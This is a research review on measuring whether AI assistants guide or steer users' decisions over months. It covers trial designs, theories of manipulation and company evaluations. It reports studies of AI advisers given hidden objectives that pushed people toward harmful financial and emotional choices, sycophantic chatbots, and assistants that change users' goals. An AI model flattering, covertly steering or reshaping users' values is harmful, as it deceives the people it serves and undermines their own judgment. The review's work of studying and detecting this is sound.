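To put both groups under the same conditions, researchers can take the assistant away from everyone or give everyone the same neutral one. Taking it away shows what people do without it, but disrupts only those who had one. They may put off decisions or open a rival chatbot, so results from the first few weeks could be misleading. Giving everyone a neutral assistant avoids this disruption and shows whether one group consults it more often. However, its advice may weaken or reinforce what users learned from the earlier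 assistant, so the result doesn't measure carry-over alone.

In Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media, both groups had the same chatbot once the researchers removed the hidden instructions, so the experiment in effect had a test period. Zhao and colleagues also surveyed participants again after a period without AI. Neither study tested whether decisions reverted.

### How users feel about the assistant

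The evidence on change over time is mostly about feelings. In the four-week British trial, participants initially rated relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points higher out of 100 for engagement than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the novelty of the relationship-seeking versions wore off and their ratings fell, and partly because ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the versions at any stage.

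*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that participants' sadness at ending their conversations, a sign of attachment, grew by about 2 points a week, and by more with relationship-seeking versions of the AI. The researchers interpret this as people wanting the AI more even as they liked it less. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been a reaction to the study ending rather than a steady build-up.

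At the end of the trial, participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, but the researchers again hadn't randomly assigned participants to these groups.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to no AI or to one of three chatbots: a sycophantic one that affirmed users' views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one that questioned what users said. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic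 one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase must have come from the participants rather than from the chatbots learning about them.

In the British trial, by contrast, participants' sense of being understood declined whichever version of the AI they used. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain why their results differed. Given these mixed results, we can't assume that people always grow closer to an assistant or always tire of it.

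In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants described their conversations as increasingly deep and intimate. Their messages also showed that they disclosed more about themselves in later sessions, whether or not the assistant was personalized. The number of disclosures rose faster when the assistant had summaries of earlier conversations, although participants didn't report a faster increase. An assistant that knows more about its users may give them more relevant advice, so growing disclosure could lead to growing influence, though the study didn't test that link.

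### Whom people turn to for advice

A month with ChatGPT made some people more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same 981-person trial as Fang, Liu and colleagues' paper. The researchers ran the trial with OpenAI and asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. At the beginning and end, participants chose one or more preferred partners for talking about personal issues. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

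The overall shift has no comparison group, because everyone used ChatGPT. The comparison between randomly assigned topics is more informative:

| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot before | Chose a chatbot after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

Using ChatGPT seems to have changed this preference only when people talked to it about personal matters or were free to do so. After adjusting for initial preferences, Shi and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the non-personal group and each of the other two.

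The first column, however, shows that the personal group was already 11 points ahead of the non-personal group at the start. Randomization should have given the three groups similar initial preferences, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap if each group contained about a third of the participants. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the analysis, so people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Adjusting for initial preferences helps, but it can't fully correct the comparison if those who stayed were also the most likely to come to like an AI.

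The trial also measured preferences only twice, so it can't distinguish a gradual change from a quick one. Other experiments by Shi and colleagues show that preferences can shift within minutes. They randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for their next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference may not be the same in everyday life, where most people's alternative to a chatbot is someone they know.

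The sycophancy trial measured each week how inclined people were to seek advice from close friends and family, and from the AI. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for people with the sycophantic chatbot than for those with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, which looks more like a quick, lasting shift than a gradual build-up. The group without AI didn't answer the weekly questions, so the trial can't show how either chatbot changed this preference compared with having no chatbot.

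People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those in the neutral group, but they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had changed perceptions but not behaviour. A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests how behaviour might change later. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more likely than those with a neutral AI to feel that they had already talked a problem through enough. They might then not mention it to a friend and miss a chance to hear a different opinion, but the experiment did not check whether this happened.

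After the first session of Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people with a personalized assistant reported being less receptive to its advice than people with an ordinary one. The difference was 0.39 points for the version that used answers from an intake survey. But receptiveness rose faster in that group, and by the fifth session the estimated gap was about half as large, a change that a one-day study would have missed.

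The same study found that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose assistant used the intake survey. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the decline could have other causes, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

All of these findings about choosing an adviser are based on stated preferences. To measure whether people change whom they consult, researchers would need to record whom they actually asked the next time they had a decision to make.

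### What people can do without it

An assistant could leave its users better or worse at making decisions alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, 67 participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

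When people's first answer was wrong, the chatbot persuaded them to change it in 81% of conversations, and accuracy on the items people had discussed rose by about 21 points on average. But people didn't get better at judging new items alone.

| When participants judged items without help | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Start of the session, before using the AI | −6.8 points, could be chance |
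| End of the session, on new items | −15.3 points |

The start-of-session result is the better test of carry-over, because participants hadn't used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −15.3 to +1.7 points, so a substantial improvement is unlikely. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the larger fall at the end of the session may reflect tiredness or a brief dependence on the AI.

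The study is weaker evidence that the chatbot made people less accurate. Everyone used it, so we don't know how accuracy would have changed in people who judged the same items without AI. Boredom by the third session might also have lowered accuracy. The final sample was also small. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

In an exploratory analysis, participants were better at spotting fake items at the start of sessions when the chatbot tended to ask guiding questions, and worse when it tended to give the answer immediately. This fits the idea that people learn more when they have to think for themselves. But the researchers didn't randomize the chatbot's approach, and it may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

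The clinicians in Nairobi had the opposite experience and seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool commented. They received coaching and repeated feedback on the same kinds of error across visits, whereas Rani and colleagues' participants discussed only 12 news items in a month. Carry-over may therefore depend on how much practice people get and whether the advice teaches them something they can reuse.

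### Predicting later decisions from early ones

Companies rarely want to wait a year to learn what an assistant does to its users' decisions. One shortcut is to predict later decisions from early ones using what economists call a *surrogate index*. It works in three steps:

1. Using records from earlier users, researchers estimate how early behaviour predicts the later decision.
2. In a new trial, they measure the same early behaviour in both randomized groups and use it to predict each person's later decision.
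3. They subtract the average prediction for the holdout from the average prediction for the group with the assistant.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an assistant will help customers build up an emergency fund within a year. Its old records show that 70% of customers who set up an automatic transfer in their first month had such a fund a year later, compared with 30% of those who didn't. In a one-month trial, 50% of customers with the assistant set up a transfer, compared with 40% of the holdout. The predicted shares with a fund are then

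- with the assistant: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%
- in the holdout: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

so the bank would predict an effect of 4 points after only a month.

The main assumption is that the assistant affects the later decision only through the early behaviour researchers measured. The relationship between early and later behaviour must also be the same in the trial as in the old records. It could differ if customers who set up a transfer on their own are more committed to saving than those who did so because a chatbot suggested it.

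An assistant that changes what its users want can break both assumptions. Over the following months, for example, its suggestions about travel and restaurants might make customers less interested in saving, and many might cancel their transfers. If only 55% of those who had set up a transfer end the year with a fund, the share in the assistant group is 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 30% = 42.5%. The true effect is then −3.5 points, so even the direction of the effect implied by the index would have been wrong. The early data would not have shown this, because customers' wants changed later.

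The four-week British trial suggests that this concern is realistic. At first, people found a relationship-seeking AI more engaging than one that wasn't, but the difference had shrunk greatly by the end of the month. Using it also increased their desire for AI companionship. The researchers note that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, before the appeal of such an AI has faded.

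Researchers could include users' goals among the early measures, or use several months of data instead of one. They can also test the surrogate index on a completed long trial of a similar assistant, by checking whether the first month's results would have predicted the last month's. Someone has to have run that trial already, so a surrogate index can shorten later trials but can't replace the first one.

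### People who leave and models that change

Dropout can make an effect seem to grow over time. Suppose an assistant raises saving by 10 points among half of its users and by 2 points among the rest, for an average of 6. If half of the less responsive users leave the study, and the same kinds of people leave the holdout, the average effect rises to (50 × 10 + 25 × 2) ÷ 75, or 7.3 points, even though the effect on each person hasn't changed. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the early effect using only people who stayed until the end, though the result then applies only to people like them.

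Longer studies also tend to lose more participants, and to lose them unevenly across groups. In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of the group without AI did not complete its two surveys.

The assistant may also change during the study. Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot, and the new one may favour different options or argue more persuasively. If the assistant's influence then grows, researchers can't tell from the monthly figures whether users have become more receptive or the assistant more persuasive.

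One solution is to keep the same model throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o for experiments between January and April 2026. The British trial used a modified Llama model, whose files researchers can download and keep unchanged indefinitely. Using a fixed model makes results easier to interpret, but by the end of a long trial, participants may be using an assistant that few other people still use.

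The alternative is to study the live product and randomize who gets the upgrade. Suppose the effect on saving, compared with a holdout, is 4 points in the third month. The company then releases a new model, and the researchers keep a random half of users on the old one for another month. If the effect is 5 points with the old model and 7 with the new one, the upgrade added 2 points. The rise from 4 to 5 came from longer use or something else that changed that month. Researchers should also log which model gave each answer, because companies may make smaller changes without announcing them.

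Very few trials of AI assistants run for longer than eight to twelve weeks, and even fewer measure users' decisions. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment measured attitudes and found no clear growth in its weekly estimates. The online retailer recorded purchases for only two months. The first Nairobi study ran for about eleven weeks and concerned clinicians' decisions about patients. Baldinger's nine months of investment records don't come from a randomized trial. No published trial seems to have randomized a consumer assistant or its advice for six months and recorded its users' decisions.

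Cost is probably one reason. A holdout trial needs about 8,800 people in total to detect a 3-point effect. Paying each of them $4 a week, the rate Velez and colleagues paid, would cost about $915,000 over six months. A company that already records its users' decisions wouldn't have to pay them to take part.

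## Telling guidance from steering

The size of a decision effect doesn't show whether it is guidance or steering. Suppose one assistant warns users that a symptom needs treatment, and the share who see a doctor rises from 30% to 50%. Another earns a commission for promoting a hotel, and the share who book it also rises from 30% to 50%. The warning helps users protect their health, but the promotion serves the hotel.

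Researchers can classify an effect as guidance or steering by looking at how the influence worked, whether it left people better off by their own goals, or whether people would approve of it if they understood it. Philosophers and economists have defended each approach, but each has a serious weakness.

### Was the influence hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

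1. A decision is your own if you can weigh the influences on it along with your other reasons.
2. You can't weigh an influence you don't know about.
3. A hidden influence therefore takes the decision partly out of your hands, even if you end up choosing well.

Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one case, friends tempt this person by parading fine martinis in front of them. In another, friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, although it leads to the better decision. In the first case, the person can see the temptation and at least try to resist it.

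But people often manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason. This is consistent, but it means that an assistant could openly pester a user into buying an upgrade without manipulating them. Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, avoids this problem with an "indifference view", on which a manipulator chooses how to influence someone without aiming to show them good reasons. Pestering would then count as manipulation, whether or not the user noticed it.

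It is also hard to say how much of an influence has to be visible. Few smokers know the psychology behind the pictures on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues think this doesn't matter, because smokers can correctly assume that health officials want them to stop. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden. By the same reasoning, an undisclosed commission is a hidden influence when an assistant recommends a hotel, because the user will assume that the recommendation depends on price and quality.

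Susser and colleagues also require that someone hides the influence on purpose. This is awkward for AI, because an assistant can mislead people without anyone having planned it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that language models learn from human writing that contains manipulation, and that training on people's approval or clicks can reward it. They describe four things that a definition might include, all of them difficult to measure:

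| Element | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Training rewards the system for influencing people | The system may not act on the incentive, or may manipulate people without one |
| Intent | The system seems to plan for its effect on people | Researchers would need to know what the system expects its actions to do |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | They may misjudge this, or say yes because the question suggests it |
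| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Nobody observes what would have happened |

Intent seems the least necessary of the four for estimating effects on decisions. A user who is misled into booking a bad hotel is no better off if nobody meant to mislead them. Covertness is more useful, although *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that relying on it as a proxy for manipulation can backfire.

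### Did users do better by their own goals?

Judging an influence by its outcome avoids having to decide what counts as hidden. The argument is simpler:

1. People have goals, such as staying healthy or paying off a debt.
2. An influence helps them if they get closer to those goals than they would have without it.
3. An assistant therefore guides people when it improves their decisions by their own goals, and steers them when it moves them for some other reason.

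This approach suits experiments, which already compare what people did with what they would otherwise have done. It can also detect open pestering and unintended flattery. To avoid crediting lucky guesses, researchers should judge a decision by what the user could have known when making it.

People may not have settled goals to judge by. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) argues that this standard conflicts with the behavioural economics finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. If someone prefers saving when a question mentions retirement but spending when it mentions holidays, it isn't clear which preference an assistant should help them act on.

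The objection is stronger for some decisions than others. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates people who already know what they want, people who struggle with self-control, and people whose preferences depend on the influence itself. An assistant that helps a person choose a career is much harder to evaluate than one that finds the cheapest direct flight for someone who asked for exactly that.

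Another weakness of judging by outcomes alone is that people can reach good outcomes by means they would resent. The calorie articles in the martini case would pass an outcome test, and so would an assistant that frightened people into healthy habits by exaggerating the risks.

### Would users approve if they knew?

Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed asking whether people would be better off "as judged by themselves". They were writing about *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing any options. The argument for their test is:

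1. People usually know better than others what makes their lives go well.
2. They can judge an influence fairly only if they have the relevant facts and can think clearly.
3. If they would approve of the influence under those conditions, it is acceptable.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that it matters which question people are asked. Someone who values making their own mistakes may be glad they chose a pension but not glad that somebody nudged them towards it. Asking only about the pension would miss their objection to the nudge.

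The requirement to think clearly is also hard to apply. In an example Pettigrew discusses, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. The worker cares much less about their retirement than about the present. If that is a mistake in reasoning, we should apply the test as if they didn't make it, and they would probably approve of the nudge. If it is just what they value, they might not approve. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is.

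The most damaging objection to judging an influence by whether people approve of it is that the influence can produce the approval. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers that plan, but if she had started with an expensive one, she might have preferred that instead. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. So approval can be weak evidence of good guidance on decisions such as emigrating or having a child, where advice could matter most.

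The three approaches often lead to the same verdict. For example, recommending a bad hotel for an undisclosed commission hides the influence, leaves the guest worse off and would annoy them if they found out. The verdicts differ when influence is hidden but beneficial, or open but harmful, so measuring all three seems better than choosing one.

### Hidden objectives in financial and emotional decisions

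*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 233 participants that Nonalgorithmic summarized, combined hidden influence with a bad outcome. Each participant was given three financial or three emotional scenarios. In the financial ones, participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. Besides the best option, they could choose one that showed signs of being a scam, one that exceeded the budget, or one with a low initial price but costly subscriptions. The emotional scenarios concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. The best option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

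Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to the neutral adviser or one of the two manipulative ones, and then rated the options again. All three advisers were versions of GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The manipulative versions were told they would earn 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one.

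| Result | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the first row. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective, so that objective added 27 points by the abstract's figures or 33 by the row's, a large effect either way. The shifts that Nonalgorithmic reported match neither the paper's abstract nor its results section, and may use a different measure.

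More than a quarter of financial preferences moved to a harmful option even with the neutral adviser. A company that only counted bad decisions made after a conversation would therefore wrongly attribute many of them to hidden objectives.

Sabour and colleagues invented both the user's needs and the options, so the "best" option was the best one for a fictional person. Participants with their own money at stake might have checked whether the suspicious product existed. But they had only just started using this assistant, and people may be less careful with one they have trusted for months.

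Few participants seemed to notice the influence. When they weren't asked specifically about hidden motives, 13.2% of those with the manipulative financial adviser mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 28.9% of those whose adviser also had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, these figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. Most participants called the manipulative advisers helpful before learning about the hidden objective, so their answers don't count as endorsement in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Researchers would have to ask them again after the debriefing to find out whether they endorsed the influence.

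Checking the advisers' facts wouldn't have helped much either. The adviser with tactics used fabricated information in only 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones. It relied far more on making people feel good, which it did in 29.8% of financial replies and 45.8% of emotional ones.

### Eight possible measures

When one option is clearly better, researchers can test whether people follow good advice more readily than bad advice. They call this *appropriate reliance*, and one way to calculate it is:

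reliance gap = share switching to right advice after a wrong first answer − share switching to wrong advice after a right first answer

If 70% of users accept a correction but 50% abandon a right answer for a wrong one, the gap is 20 points. Researchers should report both shares, because 30% and 10% would give the same gap in a group that is misled much less often. Explaining the advice may not help users tell right advice from wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. The gap also doesn't capture flattery, which encourages people to keep their first answer.

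The flip rate can be measured without knowing which choice is right. A high rate matters if someone later lets an advertiser pay to set which option the assistant favors. But when two restaurants are equally good, following the assistant's preference does no harm and saves time.

Researchers can look directly for the provider's financial interest:

profit effect = share choosing an option when it pays the provider − share choosing it when it doesn't

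Researchers need to randomize which options pay a commission, because good hotels may be better able to afford one. Salvi and colleagues did this with books. This measure can't detect steering that doesn't depend on a sale, such as a political lean or flattery.

A disclosure test shows whether an effect depends on keeping the lean hidden. A random half of the users who receive the advice also learn which option the assistant favours and why. Researchers then calculate:

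share of effect lost = (effect without disclosure − effect with disclosure) ÷ effect without disclosure

Suppose 20% of travellers would choose a hotel without a recommendation, 45% choose it with one, and 28% choose it if they also learn that the hotel paid for the recommendation. Disclosure reduces the effect from 25 points to 8, a loss of 68%. By contrast, suppose a health warning raises the share of people who see a doctor from 30% to 70%, or to 68% if the assistant also shows the evidence behind its advice. Showing the evidence reduces the effect from 40 points to 38, a loss of only 5%. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a related experiment on whether an interface that discloses manipulation can reduce the manipulation's influence, but it measures changes in beliefs instead of decisions.

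Disclosure can also weaken good advice. As Pettigrew notes, someone who learns that an option was listed first to get them to choose it may pick another just to avoid feeling duped. Other users may not read the notice, which would make a paid promotion look harmless. People also can't disclose a lean they haven't noticed.

To measure endorsement, researchers can hold an *informed review* while the decision is still reversible. They tell the user which option the assistant favoured and why, and give the best case for the alternatives. They then ask whether the user is glad of the choice and of the influence, and offer to reverse the decision at no cost. Accepting that offer is a recorded action, which is better evidence of regret than a rating. But people may endorse whatever they have, as Mary's case suggests. If 85% of those steered to one health plan keep it, and so do 85% of those steered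 to another, their approval is weak evidence of which plan suits them.

Counting how many options people consider before choosing can reveal advice that leads them to stop looking too early. In the analyst trial, for example, the agent rarely explained why someone might choose differently. Researchers can subtract the average number of options considered without the assistant from the average with it. But a good warning should narrow the options, as when someone has symptoms of a heart attack. An assistant could also steer people while offering many options, such as ten hotels that all belong to the same sponsor.

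Researchers test whether an assistant has left people less able to choose alone by scoring their decisions during a period without it, using right answers or independent raters. They subtract the holdout group's average score and treat a negative result as a warning sign. This measure won't detect a sponsor's influence on a single hotel booking, because that influence probably has no effect on anyone's later judgment.

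Finally, researchers can measure whether users' choices are becoming more alike. The chance that two randomly chosen users pick the same option is:

convergence = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

where each *p* is the share choosing one of the *n* options. With four equally popular options, the result is 0.25. If one option rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, it is 0.52. This can reveal a lean that looks reasonable in each conversation. But people should converge when the evidence strongly favours one option, and an assistant that steers different users in different directions could leave the figure unchanged.

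### Five cases

The eight measures give different results for the following invented cases:

- **Warning:** An assistant correctly tells users that a symptom needs urgent treatment.
- **Advocacy:** It argues honestly for one of two equally good savings accounts, but a coin flip chose which one, and users don't know this.
- **Flattery:** It praises a user's plan to put all their savings into a friend's failing restaurant. The developers don't know that it flatters people.
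- **Hotel:** It recommends a hotel that pays a commission, although a cheaper one nearby is just as good. It doesn't mention the commission.
- **Dependence:** It gives good advice about money for a year, after which the user can't manage a budget alone.

Ideally, a measure would raise no alarm about the warning and raise one about each of the others. The alarm in the dependence case would be about lost ability, since the advice itself is guidance. These are the results to expect from how the measures work:

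| Measure | Warning | Advocacy | Flattery | Hotel | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance gap | No alarm | Can't tell | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Flip rate | Can't tell | Alarm | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Profit effect | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Disclosure test | No alarm | Alarm | Can't tell | Alarm | No alarm |
| Informed review | No alarm | Can't tell | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
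| Options considered | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Later unaided decisions | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Convergence | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

No measure in the table classifies all five cases correctly. Counting the options people consider detects three of the four problems, but it also wrongly flags the warning. Measuring convergence wrongly flags it too, because the warning rightly sends everyone to a doctor.

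The best combination is probably a disclosure test, an informed review and a check on later unaided decisions. The disclosure test detects the coin flip and the commission. The review detects the flattery, because users learn about the restaurant's finances even if nobody has noticed that the assistant tends to praise people. The check on unaided decisions detects the dependence. None of the three flags the warning as steering.

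The flip rate could replace the disclosure test in this table, but the disclosure test seems better because it measures whether people mind the reason for the lean. Some users might be happy to let a coin flip decide between two good accounts, and for them the effect would remain after disclosure. A provider that earns commissions should also measure the profit effect, since it can calculate this from sales records without asking users anything.

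Real results would be less clear. Some people would distrust the warning once they saw an explanation with it, and some would defend the restaurant whatever its accounts showed. It also takes more people to show that advice is harmless than to detect a large problem. In the hotel example, researchers would need about 120 users per group to detect the fall from 45% to 28%. They would need more than ten times as many to show that disclosure lowers the figure for the health warning by less than 5 points.

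### When the assistant changes what people want

Measures of outcomes and endorsement both depend on users' goals, and an assistant that people consult for months could change those goals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it does this by soothing her worries about her health instead of changing her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy meals. The assistant would pass an endorsement test, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

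Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this by letting the value of an action depend on the person's state of mind when they judge it. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. The three natural ways to add up his ratings all go wrong:

- If Bob's values at each moment count, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him.
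- If only his final values count, converting him is right from the start.
- If only his initial values count, the system leaves him alone. But if he had been a believer to begin with, it would keep him one, and would even pull him back if he started to doubt.

The researchers compare eight rules of this kind and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules is that the assistant must be at least as good as no assistant by every set of values the person could come to have:

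expected value with the assistant ≥ expected value without it, for every possible set of values

In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. The rule is very restrictive as a way to design assistants, but it suggests a useful standard of evidence. If people do better by both their original goals and their current ones, it matters less which goals should count.

To apply this standard, researchers must record users' goals before the users get the assistant, including how important each goal is and which changes they would welcome. A user might write that they want to save for a house but would like to worry less about money. Six months later, the researchers record the user's goals again and judge the user's decisions by both lists.

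| | Better by later goals | Worse by later goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Better by first goals** | Good evidence of guidance | The user has moved on, and the assistant may be holding them to old goals |
| **Worse by first goals** | The assistant may have changed the goals | Good evidence of harm |

In both mixed cases, a holdout can help, because its members' goals also change. Suppose 60% of users in each group start with buying a house as their main goal. Six months later, this has fallen to 45% among those with the assistant and 55% in the holdout. The assistant then accounts for about 10 points of the 15-point fall. That doesn't make the change bad, since advice often aims to change people, as Li and colleagues point out, and someone may have learned that they can't afford a house. But researchers would know not to rely on later approval alone.

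Even approval both before and after a decision can mislead. Pettigrew gives an example in which someone is deciding whether to adopt a child, with numbers for how much they value each life:

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood at both times, so they would endorse a nudge towards it both before and after adopting. But adopting leaves them valuing their life at 12. If they had not adopted, their values would have stayed the same and they would have valued their life at 120. Researchers should therefore ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as well as which option they prefer, and compare the answers with the holdout's.

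Pettigrew's own solution is to take a weighted average of the person's present and future values. With three-quarters of the weight on the present, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. It would become legitimate only if present values had more than about 93% of the weight. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, so researchers who use this method should report the weight at which the verdict changes instead of choosing one weight for everybody.

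Recording users' goals only partly solves the problem of changed values. An assistant may already have helped form the goals of long-time users, so the record works best for new users. Writing down a goal may also make people reluctant to abandon it, so, as with first answers, it is better to ask only a random subset of users to record theirs.

Showing the record to the assistant is also risky. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants answered a questionnaire about their values, then compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. They most often preferred to consult the one that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose it 40% of the time, about 8 points more often than the adviser that argued from their values and recommended what those values favoured. The study measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they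 followed its advice. They may have enjoyed a sympathetic opponent, but an assistant that knew a user's goals could also use them to make a sponsored recommendation more appealing. Researchers should therefore keep the record separate from the assistant they are testing.

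## What AI companies and government institutes measure

AI companies publish three kinds of evidence about how their assistants influence people. They score what a model writes in test conversations, look for patterns in real chats, and run trials in which people talk to a model and then make a choice. The UK AI Security Institute has also run trials. Only the trials come close to measuring how much an assistant changes people's decisions.

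| What they measure | What it can show | What a decision effect over months would also need |
|---|---|---|
| A model's replies to test prompts | How often the model flatters people or encourages dependence | Real users and their decisions |
| Patterns in real chats | How often people ask for, and get, replies like these | Their decisions and a comparison group |
| People's choices in a trial | Whether a conversation changed a choice | Repeated use, and choices with lasting consequences |

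### Scoring the model's replies

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Some of these tests are relevant to an assistant's influence on its users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that led to 65–80% fewer replies falling short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. Alongside the update, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance, in which an AI model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence or attachment.

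OpenAI has kept using this test and reports that GPT-5.2 did better on it than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a version for users under 18. The company builds these tests from difficult conversations, so the scores don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI therefore also measured emotional reliance in live conversations, which can reveal changes in users' behaviour as well as the model's.

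Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests, which include tests of user well-being.

The Sonnet 5 result shows why it is hard to infer effects on users' decisions from these scores. Fewer people may start hopeless businesses if a model flatters them less, but more discouragement may put others off good ones. Neither score measures how many people would have started a business without the model's advice. A model that flatters people half as often could do more harm than its predecessor if its praise is more convincing or more people ask it about serious decisions.

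### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. To protect users' privacy, they used a tool called Clio, in which AI models read the conversations and researchers see only counts and general summaries:

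1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described the relevant behaviour.
3. Software grouped similar descriptions, and an AI model summarized each group without identifying anyone.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead this person about which species live there, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misrepresents their position.

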